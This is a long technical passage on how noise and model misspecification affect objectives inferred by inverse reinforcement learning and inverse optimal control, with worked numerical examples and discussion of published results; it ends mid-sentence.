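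The factor of 2 can be removed. The permitted costs form a convex set, so $\hat W\hat x$ is the point closest to zero in a convex set that also contains $\hat Wx$. No point in a convex set is farther from the set's closest point to zero than it is from zero. This replaces $2m\|x\|$ with $m\|x\|$, and the bound becomes $m/(c-m)$, the same form that Ramponi and colleagues obtained for an agent that is still learning. This bound reaches 100 per cent at $m=c/2$.

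For the one-dimensional system with $q=1$, the cost index was 1.6 for a horizon of 10 and 0.018 for a horizon of 0.1. With Yu and Ni's version of the bound, an accuracy of 10 per cent allows a matrix error of up to 0.076 for the longer horizon and 0.0009 for the shorter one.

Finding $m$ is harder. Yu and Ni derive a limit on it from the errors in the estimated gain and dynamics, and each of those estimates has its own noise limit, which depends on how varied the recorded states are and how much the gain changes over time. But their limit on $m$ contains terms that grow exponentially with the horizon, because it allows for errors that build up as fast as the size of the closed-loop dynamics matrix permits. In the one-dimensional system with a horizon of 10, an error of one millionth in the closed-loop dynamics raises the limit on $m$ above $10^{11}$. The real effect is about as small as the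 error itself, because the controller steers the state towards its target and disturbances die out. The guaranteed bound is therefore useless at the long horizon, even though that horizon has by far the better cost index. Analysts are better off estimating $m$ from repeated or resampled data and putting that estimate into the formula.

### Why no single noise level is safe for every objective

Skalse and Abate appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They ask whether a behavioural model guarantees, for every possible true reward, that the inferred reward is within a distance $D$ of the true one if the observed policy is within a distance $\delta$ of the model's prediction. They compare rewards using the STARC distance, which reaches 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

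Their first result is that a model has this guarantee exactly when it is *separating*, meaning that any two rewards more than $D$ apart produce policies more than $\delta$ apart. Suppose instead that two rewards more than $D$ apart produce policies within $\delta$ of each other, and that an agent follows the model except that it swaps these two policies, so under each reward it uses the policy the model assigns to the other. The agent never departs from the model by more than $\delta$, but an analyst who observes it under one of the two rewards will infer the other.

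Their second result is that no continuous behavioural model is separating for any $D$ below 1 and any positive $\delta$. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous, so an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies.

The reason is that an agent can be nearly indifferent between its options. If the two-option agent picks the first option with probability 0.505, the first option's utility is 0.02 higher than the second's, and if the probability is 0.495, it is 0.02 lower. These preferences are opposite, with a STARC distance of 1, so an error of 0.01 in the probability can reverse the inferred preference. Any smaller error could do the same for some agent closer to indifference.

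This is consistent with the local bounds. The local inverse amplifies noise least near $p=0.5$, by a factor of 4, and the drift from 0.02 to −0.02 is just 0.04, as the local inverse predicts. That drift is small but enough to change the sign of the inferred preference. For each agent that isn't exactly indifferent, some level of noise is low enough to keep that sign correct, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single level is low enough for all of them.

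| Probability of the preferred option | Error that reverses the inferred preference | Radius of validity for the drift bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.158 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

If an agent nearly always picks the same option, even poor data show which option it prefers, but not how strongly. If it is nearly indifferent, the data give a good estimate of how weak the preference is but may get its direction wrong. For the agent that picks one option with probability 0.505, the analyst needs 40,000 choices to reduce the standard error to 0.0025, half the distance between 0.505 and indifference at 0.5.

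How much a wrong direction matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. A small STARC distance guarantees that someone who optimises the inferred reward loses only a small share of the difference in value between the best and worst policies. An analyst who gets a nearly indifferent agent's preference backwards may lose all of that difference, but it is only $0.02\alpha$. This loss is small for an agent that chooses carefully, because $\alpha$ is small, but it may not be for a careless one. If a house buyer chooses with $\alpha$ equal to £10,000, a 0.505 probability of choosing the preferred option corresponds to a preference worth £200.

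### What excluding near-indifferent agents buys

Skalse and Abate call the example of two tiny, opposite rewards "not too concerning by itself", since few agents are likely to have rewards so close to zero. But they prove that considering only rewards above some minimum length does not fix the problem, because a long reward can still barely affect behaviour.

For example, the two-room robot's original reward is (1, 0, 2, 0) for staying in the hallway, moving to the workshop, staying there and moving back. Multiplying it by 0.01 and adding the shaping term (0, 9, −1, −10) gives (0.01, 9, −0.98, −10). Multiplying by −0.01 instead gives (−0.01, 9, −1.02, −10). These two rewards each have length about 13.5, and the distance between them is less than 0.05. Shaping has no effect on behaviour, so they rank all policies in opposite orders. A soft-optimal robot with $\alpha=1$ acts almost at random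 under either, and its choice probabilities differ by at most about 0.012 between the two.

The minimum has to apply to $c(R)$, the part of the reward left after removing shaping and redistribution. The theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee for rewards restricted in this way. If the two-option agent's utilities must differ by at least 0.2, its choice probability is either above 0.5498 or below 0.4502, so an error smaller than 0.0498 can't bring the record closer to the wrong side. About 400 choices bring the standard error down to half of 0.0498, whereas a minimum of 0.02 would require 40,000 choices to bring it down to half of the corresponding margin.

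With more than two options, the analyst also needs a maximum. Suppose two agents have utilities (20, 10, 0) and (20, 0, 10), with $\alpha=1$. Both are far from indifferent and pick the first option more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Their policies differ by less than 0.0001, but the STARC distance between their utilities is 0.5. When two agents share a best option and choose it reliably enough, their behaviour hardly shows any disagreement about the other options.

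If the length of $c(R)$ has a positive minimum and a maximum, some level of noise is safe for every reward in the range. This follows by a standard argument because the soft-optimal forward map is continuous and, with shaping and redistribution removed, maps different rewards to different policies. But the safe level may be very low. For the last pair of utilities, it would have to be below 0.0001 to rule out a STARC distance of 0.5.

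An analyst who already has a record can usually do better than this. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold before anyone has seen the agent behave, whereas a record may itself show that the agent is not close to indifferent. The analyst can first bound the drift with the ellipsoid and then compare it with the length of $c(R)$ for the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the STARC distance stays within $D$ if the reward moves by no more than about $D$ times that length. (For small $D$, about twice as much is in fact permissible, because of the factor of one half in the definition of the distance.)

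In the earlier comparison of normalisations, an error of 0.01 in one of the two-room robot's probabilities changed the least-squares reward by 0.027. Since $c(R)$ had length 1.66, the STARC distance is at most 0.008 and the inferred ranking of policies is almost exactly right. If the robot's preferences were a hundred times weaker, $c(R)$ would have length 0.017. A change of 0.027 would be larger than that, so the analyst could not rule out the opposite ranking.

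Prior knowledge may help show whether the bound holds when the record of behaviour doesn't. Skalse and Abate point out that their definition is worst-case, so a single pair of rewards can violate it. If an analyst has good reason to think that 95 per cent of agents of some kind have preferences within a certain range, and infers only rewards within that range, then a guarantee for the range holds for an agent of that kind with at least 95 per cent probability.

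## Compare the predicted drift with the drift that occurs

An amplification factor predicts how far the inferred objective would move if the analyst repeated the inference on fresh data. Fresh data from the same agent are often hard to get, but the analyst can simulate them.

### A simulation test

1. Treat the inferred objective as the true one, and compute the behaviour it produces.
2. Infer the objective from this exact behaviour, with the same software and settings as for the real record. Any error at this stage comes from the calculation and not from noise.
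3. Add noise of the expected size and kind. For sampling noise, draw as many choices as the real record contains.
4. Infer the objective again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 a few hundred times.
5. For each direction of the objective, work out the average drift and its standard deviation. Plot the standard deviation against the one that the local inverse predicts.

If the points lie on the diagonal, the first-order prediction works at this level of noise. Points above the diagonal suggest that the forward map is too curved for a linear approximation, or that the search for the best fit sometimes fails. Points below it usually mean that regularisation or a limit on the weights is limiting how far the estimates move. Each standard deviation is uncertain by about 5 per cent with 200 repetitions and about 13 per cent with 30.

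Suppose an agent has picked three options with frequencies 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 in 1,000 choices. This case is simple enough to calculate the outcome of the test directly:

| Comparison | Predicted standard deviation | Actual standard deviation | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular option against the two rare ones | 0.18 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| One rare option against the other | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0 |

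Both predictions are about a tenth too low. The popular option also comes out slightly too attractive on average, because one fewer rare choice than expected raises the inferred gap by more than one extra lowers it. In 60 per cent of simulated records with only 100 choices, at least one rare option never appears and the drift is infinite, which can also happen with two options.

The average drift needs its own column because some methods are wrong on average however much data they get. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, warn that this happens to the common approach of looking for the cost that least violates the optimality conditions. Noise can cause such an error even in the one-dimensional control problem with cost $qs^2+u^2$ and a long horizon, where the gain is $\sqrt q$. Suppose $q=1$, and the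 noise in the recorded state has a tenth of the variance of the state itself. An analyst who regresses the control on the recorded state will find a gain of $1/1.1=0.91$ and infer $q=0.83$. With a longer record, the estimate stays near 0.83 and the analyst becomes more confident in it.

The predicted drift also depends on the noise, because the analyst computes it at the inferred objective. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, refitted models of biochemical systems to 200 simulated datasets at each of three noise levels. For a pathway with 14 steps, the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue, their measure of conditioning, varied by several orders of magnitude across the refits. An analyst should therefore recompute the predicted drift at each simulated estimate, because a single figure from the real record means little if the prediction varies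 that much.

### Worst-case drift and typical drift

The amplification factor gives the drift when the whole error points in the weakest direction, but random error spreads over all directions. Suppose an analyst infers 100 unknowns from 100 measurements, each with an independent error of typical size $s$, and all the singular values are 1 except one, which is 0.01. The total length of the error is about $10s$, so the worst-case drift is $10s/0.01=1000s$. But only about $s$ of the error falls in the weak direction, where it causes a drift of $100s$. The other 99 directions together add a drift of about $10s$, which hardly changes the total. The typical drift is a tenth of the worst case, and in any one of the strong directions it is about $s$.

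If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise and $J^+$ the pseudo-inverse of the derivative matrix, the first-order covariance of the drift is

$$C=J^+\,\Sigma\,(J^+)^\top$$

The typical drift in a direction $v$ of length 1 is $\sqrt{v^\top Cv}$, and the typical total drift is the square root of the sum of $C$'s diagonal entries. Step 5 uses these predictions.

The gap between the two figures can be much larger than tenfold. For the driver recorded by one badly calibrated sensor, multiplying the typical error of 0.01 by the amplification factor of 100 gives a worst-case drift of 1. The covariance gives a typical drift of 0.014, about 70 times less, because hardly any of the error lies in the weak direction. A plot of simulated drift against the worst-case figure would put nearly every point far below the diagonal, and a reader might wrongly attribute this to the local inverse. The worst-case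 figure is still the right one when the source of the errors is unknown or somebody may have tampered with the record.

### Recovering costs from exact data

In *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents*, Zhang and Ringh (2021) did what amounts to step 2 on 500 random systems. An observer sees a series of snapshots of a group of identical agents, such as a crowd or a shoal of fish, but cannot tell which agent moved where. The agents minimise a quadratic cost with an unknown matrix $Q$ for the state and a known penalty for effort. Zhang and Ringh prove that exact snapshots determine $Q$ if the horizon is long enough, and that $Q$ is the only solution of a convex optimisation problem, so in theory a solver cannot get stuck at a wrong answer.

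Each of the 500 systems had three state variables and one control. Zhang and Ringh drew the entries of the dynamics from a normal distribution, sampled the system every 0.05 time units and generated a random $Q$. They then simulated 15 agents from random starting points for 20 time steps, without adding noise, and solved for $Q$.

The recovered $Q$ was sometimes far from the true one, yet the solver's objective function had almost the same value at both. The difference was generally several orders of magnitude smaller than the optimal value, so the objective function was nearly flat around the true $Q$. The agents' control gains were generally more accurate than $Q$, and so were the closed-loop dynamics, which describe how the state moves under the agents' control.

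The proof of uniqueness helps explain this. It shows that the solver's objective exceeds its minimum by at least a weighted sum of squared errors in the control gains. If the weights are about 1, a solver that stops within $10^{-8}$ of the minimum has found the gains to within about $10^{-4}$. But with an amplification factor of 1,000 from gains to costs, $Q$ could still be wrong by 0.1.

Zhang and Ringh link the flatness to the controllability matrix. Its columns $B$, $AB$ and $A^2B$ show how a push on the control changes the state one, two and three steps later. If the matrix is ill-conditioned, the control hardly moves the state in some direction, and changing the cost in that direction hardly changes behaviour. Across the 500 systems, the matrix's condition number ranged from 290 to 744,000. These values are high partly because the sampling interval is short, and pushes 0.05 time units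 apart have nearly the same effect. Even if the push, its rate of change and the rate at which that rate changes were perpendicular and of equal length, the condition number would be about 1,700.

Zhang and Ringh say only that they "believe" the flatness is highly related to conditioning, and their experiment does not isolate its effect. They report histograms of the errors but do not plot error against condition number. Every system in the sample was ill-conditioned, so there was no well-conditioned group for comparison. The controllability matrix depends only on the dynamics, whereas the forward map's derivative also depends on $Q$. A more direct test would compute the smallest singular value of that derivative for each system and plot it against the error in $Q$.

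Their second experiment did add noise. It used a point mass moving on a plane, for which the condition number of a closely related matrix is exactly 1. With 100 noisy datasets and between 3 and 49,953 agents, the average relative error in $Q$ was proportional to the number of agents to the power −0.53. First-order theory predicts −0.5, so it describes this case well. Comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because they also differ in noise and in the numbers of states and controls.

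Sometimes an agent's control gain can be recovered from its behaviour even though its cost function cannot. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) considers tasks that never end, in which the agent minimises its average cost per step. In one example with two state variables, each step adds the control to $s_1$ and the old value of $s_1$ to $s_2$. An agent that minimises $s_2^2+u^2$ then behaves exactly like one that minimises $\alpha s_1^2+2\alpha s_1s_2+s_2^2+u^2$, for any small positive $\alpha$. Zhang and Ringh still construct an estimator whose control gain converges to the true gain as the data accumulate. Analysts who only need to predict the agent in its present environment should therefore also measure the drift in predicted behaviour in the simulation test, since it may be small when the drift in the objective is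 large.

### Yu and Ni's three settings

Yu and Ni tested their method with noise, on a system with four state variables, two controls and unknown dynamics. At the noise level of 30 decibels, the typical error was about 3 per cent of the signal's typical size. They ran 30 trials in each of three settings and report the averages. The cost index is the smallest singular value of the forward map from costs to gains, here computed from the estimated matrices.

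| Setting | Cost index | Dynamics error | Cost error | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 trajectories of 2 s | above 0.0556 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.0007 |
| 8 trajectories of 0.2 s, starting close to the target | 0.0058 | 1.936 | 0.677 | 0.102 |
| 12 trajectories of 2 s, but only the first 0.1 s used to infer the cost | 0.0556 | 0.066 | 0.658 | 0.525 |

The dynamics and cost errors are relative errors in the recovered matrices. For the rollout error, Yu and Ni computed the best controller for the recovered cost and dynamics and applied it to the true system. They then divided the squared difference between the resulting trajectory and the expert's by the squared size of the expert's trajectory.

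The index correctly predicts that the first setting is the good one. But it differs almost tenfold between the second and third settings, while their cost errors are nearly the same. First-order theory predicts that the second setting should have been much worse than the third, because it had a smaller index and far worse estimates of the dynamics.

One likely reason is that both cost errors are about as large as this method tends to produce. An estimate with no cost on the state and equal costs on the two controls would have a cost error of 0.677, which matches the average in the second setting to three decimal places. The match is probably not a coincidence, because regularisation usually pulls weights towards zero when the data contain little information about them. Once the weights reach zero, an even smaller index can't increase the error. Setting all six weights to 1 without using the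 data would have given an error of only 0.26, so neither of the poor settings provided a useful estimate of the cost.

The settings also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the index. The second has a shorter horizon, fewer trajectories and smaller starting states. Its dynamics error was 1.936, so the method analysed the cost with a badly wrong model of the system. The third has good dynamics but discards most of the data at the cost stage. The index comes from a different matrix in each setting, after the software has weighted and trimmed the data. In the second setting, the index that measures whether the dynamics can be recovered had also fallen to the software's built-in minimum, so the true value may have been lower.

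The rollout error is 0.525 in the setting with the larger cost index and 0.102 in the other, the reverse of the expected order. However, the rollouts last 2 seconds in one setting and 0.2 seconds in the other, so a bad controller has ten times as long to go wrong. The errors are also squared, and taking square roots gives typical differences from the expert's trajectory of 3, 32 and 72 per cent for the three settings. We would need to compare the two poor estimates over the same horizon to tell which predicts behaviour better.

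In another experiment, which allows a cleaner check, Yu and Ni applied the method to two masses connected by springs, again with noise of 30 decibels, and increased the number of trajectories from 30 to 1,000. If only random noise mattered, the error should have fallen by a factor of $\sqrt{1000/30}=5.8$. The median cost error fell from 0.0635 to 0.0163, a factor of 3.9. For a chain of six masses, the factor was 4.6. Part of the error therefore probably came from sources that shrink more slowly as trajectories are added, such as the smoothing of the data.

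The choice of method also mattered. On 16 trajectories from the four-variable system, Yu and Ni's method had a median cost error of 0.059, compared with 0.334 for a standard alternative on the same recordings. The agent and the noise were identical, so no condition number of the forward map can explain the difference, but the simulation test can if the analyst runs it with the method used on the real data.

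### Sloppy models in biology

Systems biologists have argued for years about whether ill-conditioning prevents accurate inference. Their models describe networks of chemical reactions in cells, and the unknowns are mostly reaction rates. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) argued that such models are generally "sloppy", meaning that a few combinations of parameters control nearly all of a model's behaviour.

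The usual test for sloppiness uses the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the data give about each combination of parameters. For Gaussian noise of known size, this matrix is $J^\top\Sigma^{-1}J$, so its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of the noise-weighted derivative matrix. Chis and colleagues call a model sloppy if the largest eigenvalue is at least about 1,000 times the smallest, which corresponds to a condition number of about 32 for the derivative matrix. *The geometry of sloppiness* (2016) explains that the Fisher information matrix, like the local inverse, is an approximation for small noise.

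*The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes sloppiness from the inability to estimate parameters, and points out that all four combinations of the two occur in science. Sloppiness depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how large the eigenvalues are. If the noise-weighted singular values are 1,000 and 10, the condition number is 100, yet the standard deviations of the two estimates are only 0.001 and 0.1. The condition number and the amplification factor differ in the same way.

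Chis and colleagues illustrate it with a network of six genes. They simulated three ways of spending a fixed budget on experiments, each optimising a different property of the Fisher information matrix. The condition numbers below are the square roots of their eigenvalue ratios, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals are relative to the parameter values.

| Property optimised | Condition number | Average interval | Widest interval |
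|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue | 220 | 22.8% | 80.5% |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 1,100 | 16.9% | 57.8% |
| Determinant | 1,800 | 23.3% | 76.1% |

The experiments chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue, and so reduce the amplification factor, gave more accurate estimates than those chosen for the best condition number, even though their condition number was five times as large. In the 14-step pathway, adding two well-chosen experiments reduced the average interval to 4.7 per cent, although the model remained sloppy.

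These intervals are limited evidence, because Chis and colleagues derive such intervals from the Fisher information matrix as well. The table therefore compares two summaries of the same matrix rather than a prediction with an actual error. The repeated fits by Chis and colleagues are closer to a real test. When they fitted the six-gene network to 200 noisy datasets from a single experiment, most parameter estimates varied widely, and the condition numbers lay between a million and ten billion. In that case, extreme ill-conditioning accompanied poor recovery. The choice of units can't explain these condition numbers, because they use the logarithms of the parameters.

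Poorly known parameters may also make little difference to predictions. White and colleagues describe a model of cell signalling whose developers had fitted its 48 unknown parameters to 63 data points. The fit left individual parameters uncertain by factors of 50 to a million, but the model correctly predicted the results of new experiments. Similarly, Zhang and Ringh recovered gains more accurately than costs. In both cases, the errors lay mainly in directions that had little effect on the behaviour in question. A prediction that depended on those directions would have been unreliable.

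Near-flat directions can cause trouble even without noise. *Sloppiness*, a 2023 study of model assessment, notes that search algorithms may get trapped in them. An analyst who sees a large spread in the simulation test should therefore restart the search from several points on the same simulated record. If the answers differ, some of the spread comes from the search rather than the data.

### Noise or a real change?

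An analyst who infers different objectives from two records of an agent's behaviour may want to know whether the agent has changed. In *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, Cha (2025) studies decision-makers whose priorities shift over time. Cha points out that inferring the priorities separately in each period can turn small errors into large, artificial jumps in the inferred priorities.

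Suppose an agent picks the better of two options 990 times out of 1,000 in January and 995 times out of 1,000 in June. With $\alpha=1$, the inferred difference in utility rises from 4.60 to 5.29, an increase of 0.70. The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.32 and 0.45. The errors are independent, so the standard error of the increase is

$$\sqrt{0.32^2+0.45^2}=0.55$$

The increase is 1.3 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But the analyst can't conclude that the agent stayed the same either. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from −0.38 to 1.78, and at the upper end the odds of picking the better option would have risen almost sixfold.

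With so few contrary choices, comparing the counts directly is safer. There were 10 in January and 5 in June. If the agent had not changed, each of the 15 would have been equally likely to fall in either month, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur 30 per cent of the time. This calculation does not involve the steep logarithm and still works when one record contains no contrary choices. The analyst would need about 4,900 choices in each record to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change from 0.99 to 0.995.

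When the objective has several unknowns, the analyst can test them together. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two estimates, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ their covariance matrices, with the unidentifiable directions removed. If nothing has changed and the first-order approximation holds, the quantity

$$\Delta^\top(C_1+C_2)^{-1}\Delta$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are unknowns. With two unknowns, it exceeds 5.99 by chance 5 per cent of the time. The formula gives less weight to movement in the weak directions, where noise alone can cause large differences. If the simulation test has shown that the first-order covariances are too small, the analyst should use the simulated ones instead.

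Repeated comparisons produce false alarms. If nothing changes for a year, an analyst who makes an independent comparison every week, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

These tests allow only for the noise the analyst has included. Suppose the agent picked the better option 99.5 per cent of the time in both months, but in January the logging software recorded the wrong option in one choice out of 200. The January record would show a rate of 99.0 per cent. With enough choices, the difference between the months would pass any significance test, although the agent had not changed. To find out how much the recording process varies, the analyst can make two records of an agent known not to have changed, such as the same program run in both months, and measure how far apart the inferred objectives are.

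## Look for errors that the condition number does not cover

The condition number shows how errors in the record affect the inferred objective when the behavioural model is right. If the model is wrong about how the agent chooses (*misspecification*), the inferred objective will be wrong even without noise.

With $\alpha=1$, the agent that values one of two options 4.60 more than the other picks it 99 per cent of the time. If it pays no attention in 2 per cent of its choices and picks at random in those, it picks the better option 98.02 per cent of the time overall, and an analyst who assumes the exponential rule infers a difference of 3.90. After a million recorded choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.89 to 3.92, which is narrow but far from the true value of 4.60.

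To first order, the total error is

$$\text{inferred}-\text{true}\approx J^+(\varepsilon+b)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the observation noise and $b$ is the difference between the agent's behaviour and what the model predicts for its true objective. More data shrinks $\varepsilon$ but not $b$. Here $b$ is −0.0098, and multiplying it by the amplification factor of 101 gives −0.99. The actual error is −0.69, because the forward map is curved.

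The amplification factor therefore applies to model errors too, but only if the analyst knows how large $b$ is, which is rare. A worse problem is that a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics changes which directions are unidentifiable. The pseudo-inverse $J^+$ leaves those directions out, which is safe only if the analyst has removed the right ones.

### A wrong discount factor

Suppose the robot that can sweep the hallway or walk to the workshop receives a loan of 900 when it enters the workshop, and repays 1,000 when it does a job there. With a discount factor of 0.90, the repayment is worth exactly 900 at the time of the loan, so the loan doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. It is a case of potential shaping, with a potential of 1,000 in the workshop. With a discount factor of 0.91, the repayment is worth 910, and the loan changes the value of walking by

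$$(0.90-0.91)\times1{,}000=-10$$

The robot's other rewards are only 0, 1 or 2. A Boltzmann-rational robot with a discount factor of 0.90 walks to the workshop 69 per cent of the time with or without the loan. At 0.91, it still walks 69 per cent of the time without the loan, but only 0.01 per cent of the time with it.

Now suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.90 but the analyst assumes it is 0.91. The analyst knows every reward except the one for sweeping, whose true value is 1. The analyst infers a value of 1.02 without the loan and −8.98 with it. In both cases the error is 0.01 times the reward the robot expects in the workshop, which is 2 without the loan and −998 with it.

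Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state example to explain a general theorem. The theorem applies to every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the three standard ones, and to every environment where actions affect the next state. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no such model can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, on a scale where 1 means opposite rankings.

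The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Two rewards can differ by a shaping term that does not change the agent's behaviour at its own discount factor but makes the rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders at the analyst's. The analyst therefore infers the same reward whichever of the two is true. If the two are almost 1 apart, the inferred reward must be almost 0.5 or more from at least one of them. If we measure the distance at the agent's discount factor instead, the ambiguity is in the inferred reward, because rewards that fit the recorded behaviour equally well at the analyst's discount factor can be almost 1 apart at the agent's.

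Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call the result somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily and can find it hard to establish afterwards which value an agent used. But the theorem describes the worst case over all possible rewards. For the two-room robot with a true discount factor of 0.90, the damage depends on the normalisation:

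| Assumed discount factor | Staying in hallway, in workshop (moving earns zero) | Moving to workshop, to hallway (staying earns zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00, 2.00 | 8.00, −11.00 |
| 0.91 | 1.01, 1.99 | 8.94, −11.94 |
| 0.95 | 1.04, 1.96 | 16.50, −19.50 |

An analyst who correctly assumes that moving earns nothing hardly needs to worry about the discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but only if the true reward is in the restricted set.

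### Wrong dynamics and wrong beliefs

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an analyst who is wrong about the dynamics, even for only one action in one state. Here, reward can be redistributed across the possible next states without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as the expected reward stays the same. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to step right is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to step right then earns an average of 1 under either reward. If leftward moves earn the same amounts with the opposite sign, the agent behaves identically under the two rewards. On a dry grid, where every step goes in the intended direction, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

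Writing the reward as $R(s,a)$ rules out redistribution, but large shaping terms still cause errors because they depend on where the agent is likely to end up. Suppose the workshop has a potential of 1,000, the discount factor is 0.9, and the analyst thinks the sticky door opens on 95 per cent of attempts instead of 80. The shaping terms then no longer cancel, and they leave a residual of $0.9\times0.15\times1{,}000=135$.

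An analyst who knows the true dynamics can still infer the wrong reward if the agent does not know them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that the inferred reward then mixes the agent's goals with its beliefs. In one example, the inferred reward for moving left from the leftmost cell is high, although the move leaves the agent in place and earns a negative reward.

Leaving out part of the agent's situation has a similar effect. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of accessible transport. A reward that includes this preference may predict the person's present routine well, but it will probably fail when the childcare arrangements change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats the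 agent's whole world model as partly unknown and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation.

### A wrong temperature

Misjudging how random the agent is does much less harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an analyst who assumes the wrong $\beta$ for a Boltzmann-rational agent, or the wrong $\alpha$ for a soft-optimal one, still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. This holds however large the error is, because a wrong value only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. No other misspecification of either model guarantees a correct ranking.

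*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a wrong temperature as one case of an expert acting on a reward close to the true one. Another is a person who is slightly mistaken about a task's goal. In both cases, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual sampling error.

The agent must be equally random in every state, though. Suppose it chooses with $\alpha=1$ between two tools, one worth 1 more than the other. It then chooses in a hurry, with $\alpha=4$, between two routes, one worth 2 more than the other. The log-odds of the better option are 1 for the tools and 0.5 for the routes. An analyst who assumes a single $\alpha$ will conclude that the difference in value between the tools is twice that between the routes, when it is half.

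The analyst must also leave the scale of the reward free. If the hallway robot (without the loan) has $\beta=2$ and the analyst assumes $\beta=1$ but already knows the workshop rewards, the inferred reward for sweeping is 0.2 instead of 1. Walking over to do the second-best job is worth 0.9, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that it is better than sweeping.

An analyst who only wants to know which policy is best can tolerate more error. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action with some probability and always takes the best ones most often. The inattentive agent meets this condition, but a soft-optimal agent may not. Suppose sweeping were worth 2 and walking 1.8. A soft-optimal robot with $\alpha=1$ would still walk 52 per cent of the time, because it values having a choice of jobs in the workshop, so an analyst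 who assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that walking was best.

### When a better model gives a better objective

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion than Skalse and Abate, although they also start with a negative result. They measure the error in the assumed model of the agent by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of taking each action and the model's probability for that action, averaged over the agent's actions. They prove that for any dataset with continuous actions and any assumed model, there is an agent arbitrarily close to the model whose objective is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred objective exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two objectives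 under consideration.

The proof constructs an agent that follows the model under every objective except its true one. Under its true objective, the agent strongly favours tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the probability density in one such interval is a billion times higher than the model predicts. If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, fewer than one choice in a thousand falls inside it, so the agent's overall behaviour hardly changes. But if the only recorded choice is in that interval, the analyst infers almost the opposite of the true objective. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the agent's bias has to match the dataset. A longer record of typical choices would correct this mistake, whereas no amount of data corrects a wrong discount factor.

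Their positive result needs two assumptions. One is that a single objective $\theta^*$ fits the data best under the true model. The other is that the true and assumed policies are *strongly log-concave*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the objective $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. The inferred objective $\tilde\theta$ then satisfies

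$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\times\text{average KL divergence at }\theta^*$$

with the average taken over the states the agent visits. The squared error is thus at most proportional to the divergence, so improving the model tightens the limit on the error.

With unlimited data, only the assumed model has to be log-concave. Maximum likelihood finds the objective with the smallest divergence from the agent's behaviour, and the curvature of the model limits how far that objective can be from $\theta^*$. The inattentive agent's behaviour is not log-concave for differences in utility above 2.3, because its probability of picking the worse option levels off at 1 per cent. The bound still applies, because the analyst assumes the exponential rule, which is log-concave on any bounded range. The divergence is 0.0038. If the analyst knows that the difference in utility lies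 between −5 and 5, $c$ is 0.0066 and the bound on the error is 1.07, while the actual error is 0.69. For a range from −10 to 10, the bound rises to 12.9.

For a small mismatch $b$ in a single choice between two options, the KL divergence is about $b^2/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$. If $c$ is close to $p(1-p)$, the bound on the error becomes $|b|/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, which is the amplification factor times the mismatch.

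Log-concavity can fail in ordinary problems. In Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid example, going up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example shows that log-concavity can also fail for soft-optimal agents.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, by

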